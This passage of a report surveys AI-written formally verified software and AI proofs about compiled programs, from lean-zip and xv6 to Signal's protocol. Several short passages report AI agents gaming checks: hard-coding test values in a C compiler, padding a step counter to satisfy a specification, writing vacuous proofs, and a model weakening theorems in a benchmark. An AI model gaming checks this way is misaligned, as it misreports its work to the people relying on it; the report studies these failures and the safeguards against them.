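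Writing the specification helped AI find bugs even without a proof. In repeated trials, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to find a bug in the C++ code when it had only the code and the design document. When the team gave it a formal specification of the function, it missed the bug once more, then found it when they asked for a counterexample. Category Labs says that AI systems sometimes spend days trying to prove a false statement, but find a counterexample immediately when asked for one.

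The fee guarantee still depended on seven assumptions about how transactions run. It also didn't prevent the software from cancelling some transactions unnecessarily, which mattered to users. A second short property would have prevented this by requiring the software to cancel a transaction only when a later fee would otherwise be at risk, but the team thought of it only after an internal review found the problem.

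## Case reports of verified software written by AI

In 2026, several people used AI to write new programs and proofs about them, and published the results. Unlike the benchmark tasks, most of these projects started without a specification, so somebody had to decide what to prove. Other people could also download the software and try to break it.

### lean-zip

zlib is a C library for compressing data that countless programs include. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write a version in Lean called lean-zip. De Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* describes this as the work of one AI agent. Kiran Gopinathan, who tested lean-zip later and blogs as kirancodes, puts the number at ten. Claude had no special training in proofs, and both accounts say that it worked largely on its own.

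Claude first wrote a readable Lean program for zlib's format and for DEFLATE, the compression method underneath it. This program passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then stated and proved several properties, of which the main one is:

```
if    data is shorter than 2^30 bytes (1 gigabyte)
then  decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
      for every compression level
```

The one-gigabyte limit comes from Claude's proof, not from zlib. The proof needed a cap on the number of steps, and Claude chose one large enough to finish the proof. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. Claude also proved the same round-trip property for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related file format. It wrote the first version to be clear, not fast, and in February it was still working on a faster version that it would prove equivalent to the first. The essay gives no figures for lean-zip's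 size, time or cost.

Tests cannot confirm that lean-zip behaves like the original library, although De Moura writes that passing them did. The round-trip theorem doesn't show this either, because it refers to neither the original library nor the published format. If the compressor and decompressor deviated from the standard in the same way, the theorem would still hold, but no other program could read the files. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, so it doesn't limit what the decompressor does with other files, such as those an attacker would send.

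### Fuzzing lean-zip

Gopinathan tested how lean-zip handles such files by giving the code to another Claude agent over a weekend. He removed the theorems, specifications and documentation so that evidence that the code was free of bugs wouldn't lead Claude to give up early. He also removed some optional links to the original C library. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known zlib vulnerabilities. The 105.8 million runs produced four inputs that crashed the program, and Gopinathan reports two faults.

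The more serious fault was in the Lean runtime, which is written in C++ and has no proof. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes of memory. On a 64-bit machine this sum wraps round at 2^64:

```
n       =  2^64 − 1
24 + n  =  2^64 + 23,  which wraps round to 23
```

The runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then allowed the program to read up to n bytes into them. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this buffer overflow by claiming that its compressed contents were 2^64 − 1 bytes long. Five lines of Lean could trigger it without a ZIP file. Gopinathan writes that the bug affects every Lean program that creates a byte array, but an attacker could exploit it only in programs that let outsiders choose the size of a read.

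The other fault was in the part of lean-zip that unpacks ZIP archives. It read the size of the contents from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking the file's length. A tiny file whose header gave a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and halt. The standard `unzip` program checks the size first. The archive module never had any theorems, although Gopinathan describes the code he tested as purely verified.

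Both attacks on lean-zip used the same unchecked number. A proof that the archive code never requests more bytes than the file contains would have blocked both, although it would not have protected other Lean programs from the runtime bug.

Lean's developers released a fix for the runtime on 14 April, three days after the date of the latest development version that Gopinathan tested. The fix came out in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.29.1* (2026) and, for users of the previous version, *Lean 4.28.1* (2026). The affected function now reports that it is out of memory. The developers also added checks wherever else the runtime calculates how much memory to reserve, so a similar mistake should cause a crash instead of an overflow.

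The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own Lean code, which fits the record of software verified by hand. But Lean is a memory-safe language, so an unverified Lean program might have had none either. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the lack of memory errors to Lean's type system. The experiment is good evidence for writing parsers in a memory-safe language, but it shows little about what the round-trip theorem added.

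Gopinathan also reported the bug in Lean's kernel that Ramana Kumar had discovered and the developers fixed in July. According to Lean's release notes, an attacker could exploit it even against someone who checked the proof with comparator. Exploiting it required a deliberately malicious program, so it is little reason to doubt lean-zip's proofs.

### Verified Garbage

Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptographic library that the maintainers of pyca/cryptography, a widely used Python library, announced on 28 November. It includes every algorithm that pyca/cryptography uses and runs on six instruction sets: 32-bit and 64-bit x86, 32-bit and 64-bit Arm, PowerPC and RISC-V. AI wrote all of it in assembly.

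Developers usually avoid writing so much assembly because it is hard to review. But assembly is fast, and it gives them control over timing, whereas a compiler can turn harmless-looking code into code whose running time depends on a secret. Amazon's s2n-bignum had already shown how to combine hand-written assembly with proofs. The developers of Verified Garbage wanted to do the same for far more algorithms and processors, and used AI to do the work:

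1. AI writes a Lean specification of each algorithm and a Lean model of each instruction set.
2. People review the specifications and the models.
3. AI writes assembly for each algorithm on each instruction set.
4. AI proves that, on the model, the assembly computes what the specification requires and runs in constant time, meaning that its timing doesn't reveal secrets.
5. AI looks for ways to make the assembly faster, and proves the new version too.

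People don't have to read the assembly or the proofs, so the AI can use optimisations too complicated for a reviewer to follow. The Everest team had found the same advantage with Curve25519, but experts had to write that code and its proof.

The developers call the library's performance "exceptional". They published charts of its single-core throughput relative to OpenSSL 4.1.0 on an AMD Ryzen 9 9950X and an Apple M1 Max, covering encryption, hashing, key agreement and signatures, including the newer ML-KEM and ML-DSA. For complete TLS connections, they compared it with Amazon's AWS-LC instead. They warn that the ratios depend on the processor, and that they had put the most work into optimising for modern 64-bit x86 and Arm chips like the two tested. The benchmarks are therefore a poor guide to its speed on PowerPC, RISC-V or 32-bit processors.

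They say they have "complete confidence in the correctness of the assembly", but only if the specifications and processor models, which AI also wrote, are right. They describe the library as an experiment in whether this approach works, and expect people to be sceptical of it. Developers can already use it in real programs, though, because they have published it as a Rust package, along with an add-on that lets the TLS library rustls use it.

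The human review is probably the weakest part, given how poorly the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's experiment spotted wrong assertions. But these reviewers maintain cryptographic software for a living and can compare most of the specifications with published standards. Using the library with other software should also expose many mistakes. If the AI wrote a wrong formula into the ML-KEM specification, as happened in libcrux, it would then have to write assembly that computed the wrong formula, and the library would fail to agree on keys with any other library.

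A missing check would be harder to notice. libcrux accepted some signatures it should have rejected, but it handled every valid signature correctly, so ordinary use would never have revealed this. The processor models could also contain mistakes. Verified Garbage is so new that outsiders have had almost no time to search it for either kind of error.

### A Python interpreter

Anthropic's October 2026 report is mainly about proofs for 123 existing libraries, but the project also produced a new interpreter for a subset of Python. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, explains that AI wrote the interpreter in Rust and used Verus to prove that it follows the semantics of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code.

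Someone first had to work out Python's semantics because, as Andrews and Zhang (2026) point out in *Formalizing CPython*, the language has no precise written definition. Its manual gives little detail on odd cases, and in practice the correct behaviour is whatever CPython does. So even if the interpreter provably meets its specification, the specification may not match CPython.

To check this, the project ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and the results agreed for 99.95% of them. According to OpenNET, the differences in the other 850 or so were known edge cases. Because the verified interpreter was proved to meet its specification, this was mostly a test of the specification, and like any test it may have missed rare mistakes.

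Andrews and Zhang used Claude Opus 5.5 to copy CPython's own functions into Lean, line by line. The copies aren't meant to replace CPython, but they show how easily an AI can produce valid proofs that are useless. Agents tested each copy against real Python on at least 50,000 inputs and then proved something about it. Other agents reviewed the first batch, and fewer than half of the functions they checked passed. One typical theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero, which is true even of a function that always crashes.

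After that, the reviewing agent checked whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy each theorem. In the file that implements Python's types, the number of accepted functions rose from 0 to 135 out of 142 over five reviews. In other files, the number sometimes fell when a reviewer found that an accepted proof was wrong about real Python and the agents had to withdraw everything that relied on it. For example, one copy assumed that requests for memory always succeed, so a valid proof about the copy did not hold for the real program. By 9 November, Andrews and Zhang had 613,318 lines of Lean and 4,071 accepted functions, and had covered 16% of CPython.

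### Textbook algorithms in F*

*Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (Swamy, 2026) gives the fullest account of how a person and an AI arrive at a good specification. Nik Swamy, who works on F* at Microsoft, asked agents using Claude Opus 4.6 to pick algorithms from a standard textbook, implement them and prove them correct. The agents chose about 50, including sorting methods, search trees and ways of finding the shortest route through a network. They soon had about 10,000 lines, and after about a month they had more than 100,000, none written by Swamy.

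Most of that month was spent on specifications. The table shows conditions the agent proved at different stages for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a starting point to every other point in a network.

| What the agent proved | A wrong program that also satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The distance from the start to itself is at most 0 | Report 0 for every point |
| If a certain flag is true, no reported distance can be improved by adding one more step | Always set the flag to false |
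| No reported distance is greater than the true one | Report 0 for every point |
| Every reported distance equals the one a simpler reference function computes | None, if the reference function is right |

The agent also proved the reference function correct, meaning that no route is shorter than the distance it gives and some route has exactly that length. By then Swamy had given feedback on this algorithm about a dozen times. The flag in the second row came from an unnecessary loop, which the agent had perhaps copied from a different algorithm in the same chapter. Several rounds of AI review missed the loop, and Swamy noticed it himself.

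A reviewer still has to read about 5,000 lines of specification, roughly 100 per algorithm. This is far less than the whole, but the reviewer must know both the algorithm and F*. When Swamy published the work in March, the review was unfinished, and he warned that the quality of the specifications varied a lot. His list of what the agents had proved came from an AI review, and he told readers to take it with "a big grain of salt".

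Better tools can reduce what people have to review. At first, the proofs did not rule out a program running forever, so a reader had to check every loop by hand. Swamy's colleague Gabriel Ebner added a feature that automatically checks that loops end, and after seeing a few examples the agent used it on nearly every loop. The agent also found a limitation in the feature and helped the team fix it by writing a small example that showed the problem.

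### The CertiRocq proof

CertiRocq is a verified compiler for functional programming languages. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, one of its developers describes how Claude Opus 4.6 proved one step of the compiler correct. The step rewrites a program so that every intermediate result has a name. The proof has 7,800 lines of Rocq and took about 96 hours. The developer had once tried to write the proof by hand but gave up because it would take too long.

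The developer had already published a proof for a similar step, which had taken several months, and told Claude to use the same technique. When Claude got stuck, the developer worked out the reasoning and explained it in ordinary English, but didn't write any of the proof. Claude often worked for hours without supervision.

At the rate Leroy reported for CompCert, one person would have needed almost seven months to write 7,800 lines of Rocq. Lines of proof are a crude measure of labour, and part of the saving came from the earlier proof, but the reduction is still very large. Much of the work that Claude took over was tedious. In ImperialViolet's *zstd lean* (2026), a programmer recalls spending entire days trying to prove simple statements, and sometimes discovering after many hours that the statement was false.

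Claude later extended the CertiRocq proof to programs that never stop and to a richer source language, though "not without frustration and limitations". In a separate project, an AI spent a weekend turning a 45-page handwritten proof about a language for describing smart contracts into 4,400 lines of machine-checked proof. It found a small mistake in the handwritten proof, which the developer could fix.

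### Successes and abandoned attempts

Each of these projects is strong evidence that AI can do this kind of work, since a machine checked the proofs. But people published them because they had worked, and nobody has to report an abandoned proof, so we can't infer from these reports how often such projects fail or how much a typical one costs.

Swamy does mention one failure. In 2025 he and a colleague wanted AI to verify algorithms from the same textbook. They had trained models on more than a million lines of F*, but soon realised the models weren't good enough and set the project aside. He wrote about this in a post on the attempt that succeeded, and might never have done so otherwise. The two attempts suggest that AI models improved a great deal in less than a year.

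The people involved were also unusually well qualified. Swamy's team could change the proof tool when it got in the way, and CertiRocq's developer had invented the technique that Claude used. Morrison works for the organisation that makes Lean. In the talk *Lean for AI, AI for Lean*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), described ten agents that built a small verified programming language in a weekend, with 52 theorems and about 7,400 lines of Lean. He didn't touch the code, but when one agent got stuck, he told it which page of the documentation to read. A company with no experience of formal verification would probably need more time, and might not notice when the agents had proved something useless.

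The quoted times are also hard to turn into costs. During his month, Swamy checked on the agents once or twice a day while he did other work, so he spent much less than a person-month of labour. The full cost would also include the agents' computing and the review that remained.

The choice of software matters too. Dodds considers compression formats, cryptography, textbook algorithms and compilers the easiest kinds of software to specify. The Python interpreter was harder in one respect, since nobody had written an exact definition of Python, but it covers only a subset of the language, and its developers could compare it with CPython as often as they liked.

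### A C compiler without a proof

AI can also write large programs without proofs. In February 2026 Anthropic published a C compiler of about 100,000 lines that Claude agents had written in two weeks for less than $20,000. It could compile a version of Linux that starts, as well as SQLite and PostgreSQL, two widely used databases. Leroy spent three person-years on CompCert, mostly on its proof.

Nobody has verified Anthropic's compiler. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* reports that it contains values hard-coded to satisfy its tests, and predicts that it won't generalise. That prediction is too harsh, because a compiler that had only memorised its tests couldn't compile Linux. But users can't tell which programs it will compile wrongly. Random testing found hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM after both had been in heavy use for years, so a compiler written in two weeks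 probably has many.

A theorem like CompCert's would rule out this kind of cheating, because it isn't limited to the programs in a test suite. De Moura writes that a proof "cannot be gamed", which is true if somebody has settled on the right theorem before the AI starts work. Swamy's agents wrote their own specifications and found a way to game them. He had asked for proofs of how many steps each algorithm takes, which meant adding one to a counter at every step. In some early versions, the agent didn't count the steps and instead added a large number to the counter at the end. Swamy now thinks it might have been better to agree on all the specifications before letting the agents write the code and the proofs.

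## Case reports of AI proofs about existing compiled programs

A verified replacement helps only the people who switch to it. In the autumn of 2026, several groups instead used AI to prove properties of existing programs, and most of these groups worked on the compiled binary. Users can keep the program they have, and a proof about the binary doesn't require trusting the compiler. But the AI has to reason about code that its developers didn't write with proofs in mind.

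### Turning a fuzzing harness into a theorem

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published the largest of these projects on 22 October. The team worked with Theorem, a formal-methods company, and took its 123 libraries from OSS-Fuzz, as Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports. OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that fuzzes open-source software continuously. Its libraries come with test harnesses, so somebody has already decided which functions should withstand untrusted data and how to call them. A harness for a library that reads JSON, a common text format for data, might look like this:

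```
harness(data, size):
    text := copy of data, with a zero byte at the end
    doc  := parse(text)
    if doc is not null:
        print(doc)
        free(doc)
```

Instead of testing the harness on many inputs, the Anthropic team had Claude prove a theorem about it. Following the description in EconoTimes, the theorem for each harness is roughly:

```
for every sequence of bytes x shorter than 64 MB,
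every run of the compiled harness on x, in the machine model,
exits normally, with no crash, no memory-safety error
and no failed assertion
```

The number of such sequences has more than 150 million digits, so a fuzzer can try almost none of them. The theorem also covers assertions, some of which have nothing to do with memory, so it is a little stronger than memory safety.

Claude had to prove this about machine instructions. The loop of the copy routine from the start of this report could look like this on a RISC-V processor, if n is at least 1:

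```
loop:  lbu   t0, 0(a1)      load a byte from src
       sb    t0, 0(a0)      store it in dst
       addi  a1, a1, 1      move to the next byte of src
       addi  a0, a0, 1      move to the next byte of dst
       addi  a2, a2, -1     one byte fewer to copy
       bnez  a2, loop       repeat unless none are left
```

The loop invariant is the same as before but now describes registers. After i passes, a0 holds the address of dst plus i, a1 holds the address of src plus i, and a2 holds n − i. The instructions don't record where dst ends. If the loop ran too far, in the model it would overwrite whatever came next, which might be the routine's return address. So the proof has to track the contents of every relevant part of memory, which makes it very long and tedious.

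The finished proofs cover 239 entry points and come to about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per entry point. OpenNET gives about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or 33 per instruction. In Anthropic's own example, the JSON library cJSON, 391 lines of C needed about 630,000 lines of proof. That is about 1,600 lines of proof for each line of C, compared with 23 for seL4.

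Part of the reason is that the proof also has to deal with the C library musl and the startup code included in each binary. Length matters much less when nobody writes or reads the proof by hand. It still matters somewhat because a computer has to store and recheck the whole proof, and a small edit to the source can make the compiler change instructions throughout the binary.

### Bugs in the libraries, and what "no crash" leaves out

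While trying to prove the libraries safe, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes. OpenNET's example is a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A library can't be proved safe if the harness can reach such a bug, so the theorem has to be about the repaired version, and users are no safer until they install that version.

Attempting a proof seems to be a good way to find bugs even when the proof isn't about the binary. Andrews and Zhang used agents to copy CPython's functions into Lean, and the work produced 418 bug reports. Most were minor, but about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. Their method has a weakness that proofs about the binary avoid, because each Lean copy may differ from the original function.

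The no-crash property is weak, because a JSON library that rejected every document would satisfy it. The theorem also covers only the functions the harness calls, in the way the harness calls them, so an application that frees the same document twice may crash despite the proof.

The machine model is also narrow. It has one thread and a fixed amount of memory, and it assumes static linking, which puts all the library code inside the binary. Most Linux programs use dynamic linking, which loads shared libraries from separate files when the program starts. A proof about a fixed sequence of bytes doesn't apply to those programs, because the bytes they run depend on which library files the machine has.

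For someone who runs libexpat on an ordinary PC, the RISC-V proof is good evidence, though it isn't a proof about their program. A missing length check in the C source would normally cause an overflow on both processors, so ruling out the overflow on RISC-V makes such a mistake in the source unlikely. The proof doesn't rule out compiler mistakes specific to the PC version, or errors in fast routines that some libraries include only for x86. It also doesn't cover older 32-bit machines, where a multiplication that fits in 64 bits can wrap around.

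OSS-Fuzz covers more than 1,000 projects, so the 123 libraries are a minority, and they may have been easier than the rest. We can't infer from their number how often an attempt fails.

For one program the team proved much more. OpenNET reports a proof that the Linux kernel's zlib code follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. A file in this format has a two-byte header, the compressed data, and a four-byte checksum of the original data. The standard's rules for the header and checksum include:

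```
header:    256 × (first byte) + (second byte) is a multiple of 31

checksum:  A = 1 + the sum of all the bytes              (mod 65,521)
           B = the sum of A's values after each byte     (mod 65,521)
           the file stores 65,536 × B + A
```

For the text "abc", whose bytes are 97, 98 and 99, A takes the values 98, 196 and 295. B, their sum, is 589, and the stored number is 38,600,999. Skipping the checksum would never crash a decompressor, but it would violate the standard.

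This theorem rules out deviations from the published format, which lean-zip's round-trip theorem does not. Proving it required an existing specification, and most of the other 123 libraries have none as exact.

### A whole kernel on a model of the hardware

Nickolai Zeldovich, who co-wrote Anthropic's report with 14 others, had already published a proof about an entire operating-system kernel. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like system that students use to learn how kernels work. Its 6,657 lines of C and assembly compile to 8,725 RISC-V instructions. They changed the existing kernel only to fix bugs and make a few small adjustments, such as disabling unsafe code that students use for debugging.

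xv6 is smaller than seL4, but it does things that seL4's proof leaves out. It runs on several processor cores at once, and interrupts can stop it at almost any point, even inside the kernel. It also has a file system, which has to survive a power cut. The proof covers all of this, as well as the start-up code and the assembly. The model of the processor is the one that RISC-V International, the body behind the design, has adopted. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added models of shared memory, a disk, serial ports and power failures.

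Concurrency is the hard part, since eight cores can interleave their steps in an astronomical number of ways. Separation logic avoids going through them by recording who owns which piece of memory, much as Rust's compiler does. Its rule for two programs running at the same time is:

```
from    {P1} C1 {Q1}   and   {P2} C2 {Q2}
infer   {P1 * P2}  C1 and C2 together  {Q1 * Q2}
```

The star means that the two conditions describe separate pieces of memory. If neither program can touch what the other owns, the order of their steps doesn't matter, and each can have its own proof. Shared data belongs to a lock. A core owns the data while it holds the lock, and when it releases the lock, the data must be in the condition that the next owner will rely on.

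Kaashoek and Zeldovich applied this below the level of single instructions, because one instruction can read memory several times, and another core may write between those reads. Claude Code wrote the proofs, while they designed the overall framework and many of the intermediate specifications. They also wrote prompts that totaled about three times the length of their paper.

The final theorem is about what a person sees on the screen. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a short list of error messages. The theorem also covers a few other commands, combinations of them, and files that should still be there after a restart. It doesn't cover everything a user might do. For instance, a user can overwrite the shell, the program that reads commands. After that, the theorem doesn't guarantee what the screen will show, though it still guarantees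 that the kernel stays intact.

The theorem restricts which outputs the kernel can produce but doesn't guarantee that it produces any, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich respond that anyone can run xv6 in a simulator and watch it print. They haven't proved that every process keeps making progress. They also haven't proved that one process can't learn another's secrets, a property seL4's developers have proved for their kernel.

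The work took 102 days from the first idea and produced about 1.6 million lines of Rocq. Even if both authors worked on it full time, that is less than seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for the first seL4 proof. The comparison is rough, because the kernels and theorems differ and the MIT researchers could build on what people had learned since 2009. But a difference that large would be hard to explain without AI.

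The proof exposed 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel. It also exposed an error in the official processor model and another in the tool that translates this model into Lean. The model is part of the trusted computing base, and trying to prove a real kernel against it was a good way to test it.

### Signal's handshake and ratchet

Google DeepMind chose a program whose security is much harder to define. Signal is a messaging app, and WhatsApp uses the same encryption protocol. On 10 November, Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, announced proofs about libsignal, the library that implements the protocol. The technical report is by Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, and their system works like this:

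1. People work with an AI agent to write a specification in Lean, and approve it.
2. A formal semantics of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm design, defines what each machine instruction does.
3. A team of prover agents tries to prove, without human help, that the binary meets the specification.
4. A gatekeeping step accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms it against the approved specification.

The last step matters because models sometimes cheat, as GPT-5.5 did in the Vero benchmark. A prover agent cannot pass by quietly weakening a theorem, because the gatekeeper compares the proof with the version of the theorem that people approved.

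Signal's protocol has two main parts. A handshake, PQXDH, lets two people agree on a secret key even if one of them is offline. After that, a ratchet keeps changing the key. In its simplest form, the ratchet uses two functions, G and H, that are easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse:

```
message key i     =  G(chain key i)
chain key i + 1   =  H(chain key i)
```

Each phone deletes the old keys as it goes. Someone who steals the phone and finds chain key 50 can compute key 51 but can't work back to key 49, so earlier messages stay secret. This property is called forward secrecy. It doesn't protect later messages, so the phones also keep exchanging fresh secrets and mixing them into the chain. A thief who copied the keys once and then lost access is locked out after the next exchange, which is called post-compromise security. The current version, the Triple Ratchet, gets some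 of these fresh secrets from a method meant to resist quantum computers.

The DeepMind team proved both of these properties for libsignal, along with secrecy of the handshake and authentication, which means roughly that a message that appears to come from Alice did come from her. The proofs contain about 6.5 million lines of Lean. (The summary of Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives "over three million", and Chaudhuri and colleagues don't explain the difference in their abstract.) The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics that people have to trust.

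The project took five people four weeks. According to Schock (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, DeepMind told reporters that such work used to take teams of experts years. Project Everest makes that believable, since its team planned for five years and never finished its handshake proof. But the Everest team was writing new code as well as proving it, so the two projects didn't do the same job.

Reading 26,000 lines of Lean properly would also take one person more than three weeks at 200 lines an hour, and the reader would have to understand both Arm processors and cryptography. Other projects can reuse the processor semantics, so many people will eventually have reason to check that part, but the definitions of Signal's security properties are specific to Signal.

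### Symbolic and computational proofs

The DeepMind team gave two kinds of security proof, which make different assumptions about the attacker. In a symbolic proof, messages are expressions and the attacker can manipulate them only by fixed rules. For example:

```
from  encrypt(k, m)  and  k,   the attacker can get  m
from  a  and  b,               the attacker can build the pair  (a, b)
```

The attacker controls the whole network and may apply the rules as often as they like. A secret is safe if no sequence of steps produces it. This is a good way to find mistakes in the logic of a protocol, such as a reply that an attacker can replay in another conversation. But the rules include no way to break encryption, so it is perfect by assumption.

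Real encryption can fail in ways that the rules don't mention. Some ciphers work by combining the message with a secret stream of bits, where ⊕ means "flip the bits of one number wherever the other has a 1":

```
c  =  m ⊕ s
```

An attacker who knows that m is "yes" can, without being given the secret stream, send c ⊕ "yes" ⊕ "no!" instead, and the recipient will decrypt it as "no!". Protocols prevent this by attaching a code that shows whether anyone has altered the message, but a symbolic proof wouldn't reveal that the code was missing unless somebody had added a rule for this attack.

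In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker can be any program that runs in a realistic amount of time. The conclusion is a limit on the attacker's chances, typically of this form:

```
chance of breaking the protocol
   ≤  N × (chance of breaking one of its building blocks)
      + a tiny remainder
```

Here N might be the number of conversations. The proof shows how to convert any successful attack on the protocol into an attack on a building block, such as the elliptic-curve problem or the post-quantum method. This guarantee is much closer to what people mean by security, but it is usually harder to prove, so researchers have often settled for symbolic proofs of large protocols.

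Neither kind shows that the building blocks are secure, which has become a more practical concern since the US agencies' warning of 2 December. PQXDH combines elliptic-curve secrets with one from a post-quantum method, so an attacker would have to break both to read the messages. But it authenticates the two people with elliptic curves alone, so if somebody broke those, the theorem about authentication would no longer be useful, even though it would still be true.

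In all of these proofs, the agents also had to connect the protocol to the binary, because a program can fail to check a signature even if the protocol it implements is secure. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their results as the first to connect protocol-level security with "the unmodified code of a widely used cryptographic protocol implementation". That narrow claim seems right. VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) makes the broader claim that nobody had verified an implementation of a widely deployed protocol by any method. This is hard to reconcile with Bert13, an earlier verified implementation of TLS 1.3.

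### Testing the Signal specification, and what it excludes

A specification of secrecy can easily be too weak, so the DeepMind team tested theirs by putting two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. Schock reports that in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the changed version was insecure.

Proving the old code insecure is better than failing to prove it secure, because a failure might only mean that the agents weren't good enough. A proof of insecurity normally has to exhibit an attack that satisfies all the theorem's assumptions, which also shows that those assumptions don't contradict each other, at least for the old code. However, two bugs are a small sample, and the team knew about both beforehand. The test also can't reveal a requirement that nobody has thought of.

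The proof revealed no new flaws in the parts of libsignal it covered. This isn't surprising for a small, heavily studied piece of code, and it contrasts with the hundreds of bugs in Anthropic's libraries.

The proof is about a compiled harness that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, not the Signal app or all of libsignal, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026). It does not cover group chats, WhatsApp's software, or Signal's Android and iPhone apps. A bug in those apps that attached the wrong photo to a message or sent the message to the wrong contact would therefore not contradict any theorem.

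VPNLab.io's exclusions also include side channels and key generation, either of which could defeat the proved properties directly. For example, if a phone generates predictable keys, an attacker can guess them. This happened in Debian, a version of Linux, when a change to OpenSSL left only about 32,768 possible keys of each common type, and nobody noticed until 2008. Every message encrypted with one of those keys was easy to read, however good the protocol was.

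### Programs for ordinary PCs

Most servers and many PCs use x86 processors, which have a far messier instruction set than RISC-V. Zellic and V12 began working on x86 in mid-September 2026 and published a first result six weeks later. Leip describes the theorem as covering a complete run of a Linux program, from when the system starts it to when it exits. During the run, the program reads input, writes output and allocates memory.

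The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's `main` function ends in a specified way. It does not rule out a crash before `main`, while the standard C library, glibc, is setting things up, but it limits what the program may have written in that case. As with xv6, someone has to run the program to check that it ever reaches `main`.

Much of the work was in proving the code that runs before `main`. A plain C program with glibc on x86 executes around ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as one with musl on RISC-V. The glibc start-up code also selects different versions of common routines for different processors, and the proof covers only the versions selected on the team's own machine. The string-comparison routine selected there has 45 jumps, compared with 4 in musl's.

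Leip's model requires statically linked programs that always load at the same address. Most Linux distributions now build programs that load at a random address, because this makes attacks harder, so the verified binary differs somewhat from those people usually install. Zellic calls the release a research preview and plans to publish more. So far it is good evidence that AI and a few experts can build a usable x86 model quickly, but it reveals little about how fast they could use that model to verify a hundred libraries.

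Another x86 model, Kraken, came out of a workshop that Google and Lean's developers held in December 2025. According to June slides by Lean (2026), its scope is sequential software that computes with common registers and memory. A common way to prove things about code is to use a tool that turns the program and its specification into a list of logical formulas, but the slides report that this has not yet scaled up in proof assistants. Andres Erbsen of Google reduced the problem to a minimal challenge for people to work on. The projects from October and November suggest that AI agents can make substantial progress by brute effort even if nobody finds an elegant solution.

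### The WireGuard attempt

Galois and Math, Inc. plan to verify the handshake in the Linux kernel's WireGuard code, about 1,200 lines of C. RAND's Center for AI, Security and Technology conceived the project and is paying for it. The hope is to reduce the work from person-years to days or weeks. Galois's description still lists both a finished proof and an analysis of what went wrong as possible results, and reports neither.

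The two companies are working separately on the same code. Galois uses VST, an established set of Rocq tools for proofs about C, while Math, Inc. uses newer tools in Lean. If only one succeeds, the result will be evidence about the tools as well as the AI. A VST proof is about the source code, so anyone relying on it has to trust the compiler that builds the kernel.

Meanwhile, the protocol may change. Jason Donenfeld, who created WireGuard, wrote to its mailing list on 2 December that he had begun investigating a second version because of AI's advances against cryptography (Donenfeld, 2026, *Post Quantum WireGuard, WireGuard v2, ongoing AI discoveries, and so forth*). He expects to have to give up elliptic curves, which the present handshake depends on. Until then, worried users can add a secret 256-bit key that both sides share in advance.

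A proof that the current code is memory-safe and follows its specification would remain valid, but a new handshake would need a new specification and proof. The loss is small if AI can do this work in weeks, whereas it might have taken most of a career with the methods of 2009.

### How the projects compare

The table leaves out hardware, which all of the proofs assume works as the model says.

| Program | Property | Platform | What people have to trust | Size and effort |
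|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 open-source libraries | 239 harnesses exit normally on every input under 64 MB | RISC-V, one thread, static linking | Rocq, the models of the processor and Linux, the stated property | About 180 million lines of Rocq |
| xv6 kernel | The kernel stays intact, and the console shows only allowed output | RISC-V, eight cores | Rocq, the models of the processor, memory and devices, the stated property | 1.6 million lines of Rocq in 102 days |
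| Signal harness | Secrecy and authentication for one-to-one messages | AArch64 | Lean, about 26,000 lines of specifications and semantics, cryptographic assumptions | 6.5 million lines of Lean, five people for four weeks |
| A small glibc program | Every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way | x86, one thread, static linking | Lean, the models of one processor and of Linux, the stated property | About six weeks, including the model |
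| WireGuard handshake (planned) | Follows the protocol specification and is memory-safe | C source in the Linux kernel, on Galois's route | Rocq or Lean, the semantics of C, the compiler | No result yet |

Proof length is a poor guide to how much work a proof takes. The xv6 proof has about 180 lines per machine instruction, more than five times OpenNET's figure for the libraries, probably because of concurrency and the detailed hardware model. An agent also does far less work for a line it gets right the first time than for one it finds after fifty failures.

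The effort in weeks doesn't include the cost of the AI's computing, which may be more than the cost of people's time. Anthropic and Google also make the models they used, so they can afford usage that an outside organisation might not. The people had unusual expertise too. Zeldovich and Kaashoek have spent much of their careers on operating systems and their verification, and the DeepMind team included specialists in cryptography.

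The companies' interest in good publicity is less of a problem here than for most claims about AI, because it can't make a proof checker accept a false step. The xv6, Signal and x86 developments are all public, so anyone with enough computing power can recheck them. The interest in publicity could still have affected which programs the companies chose and which failures they mentioned.

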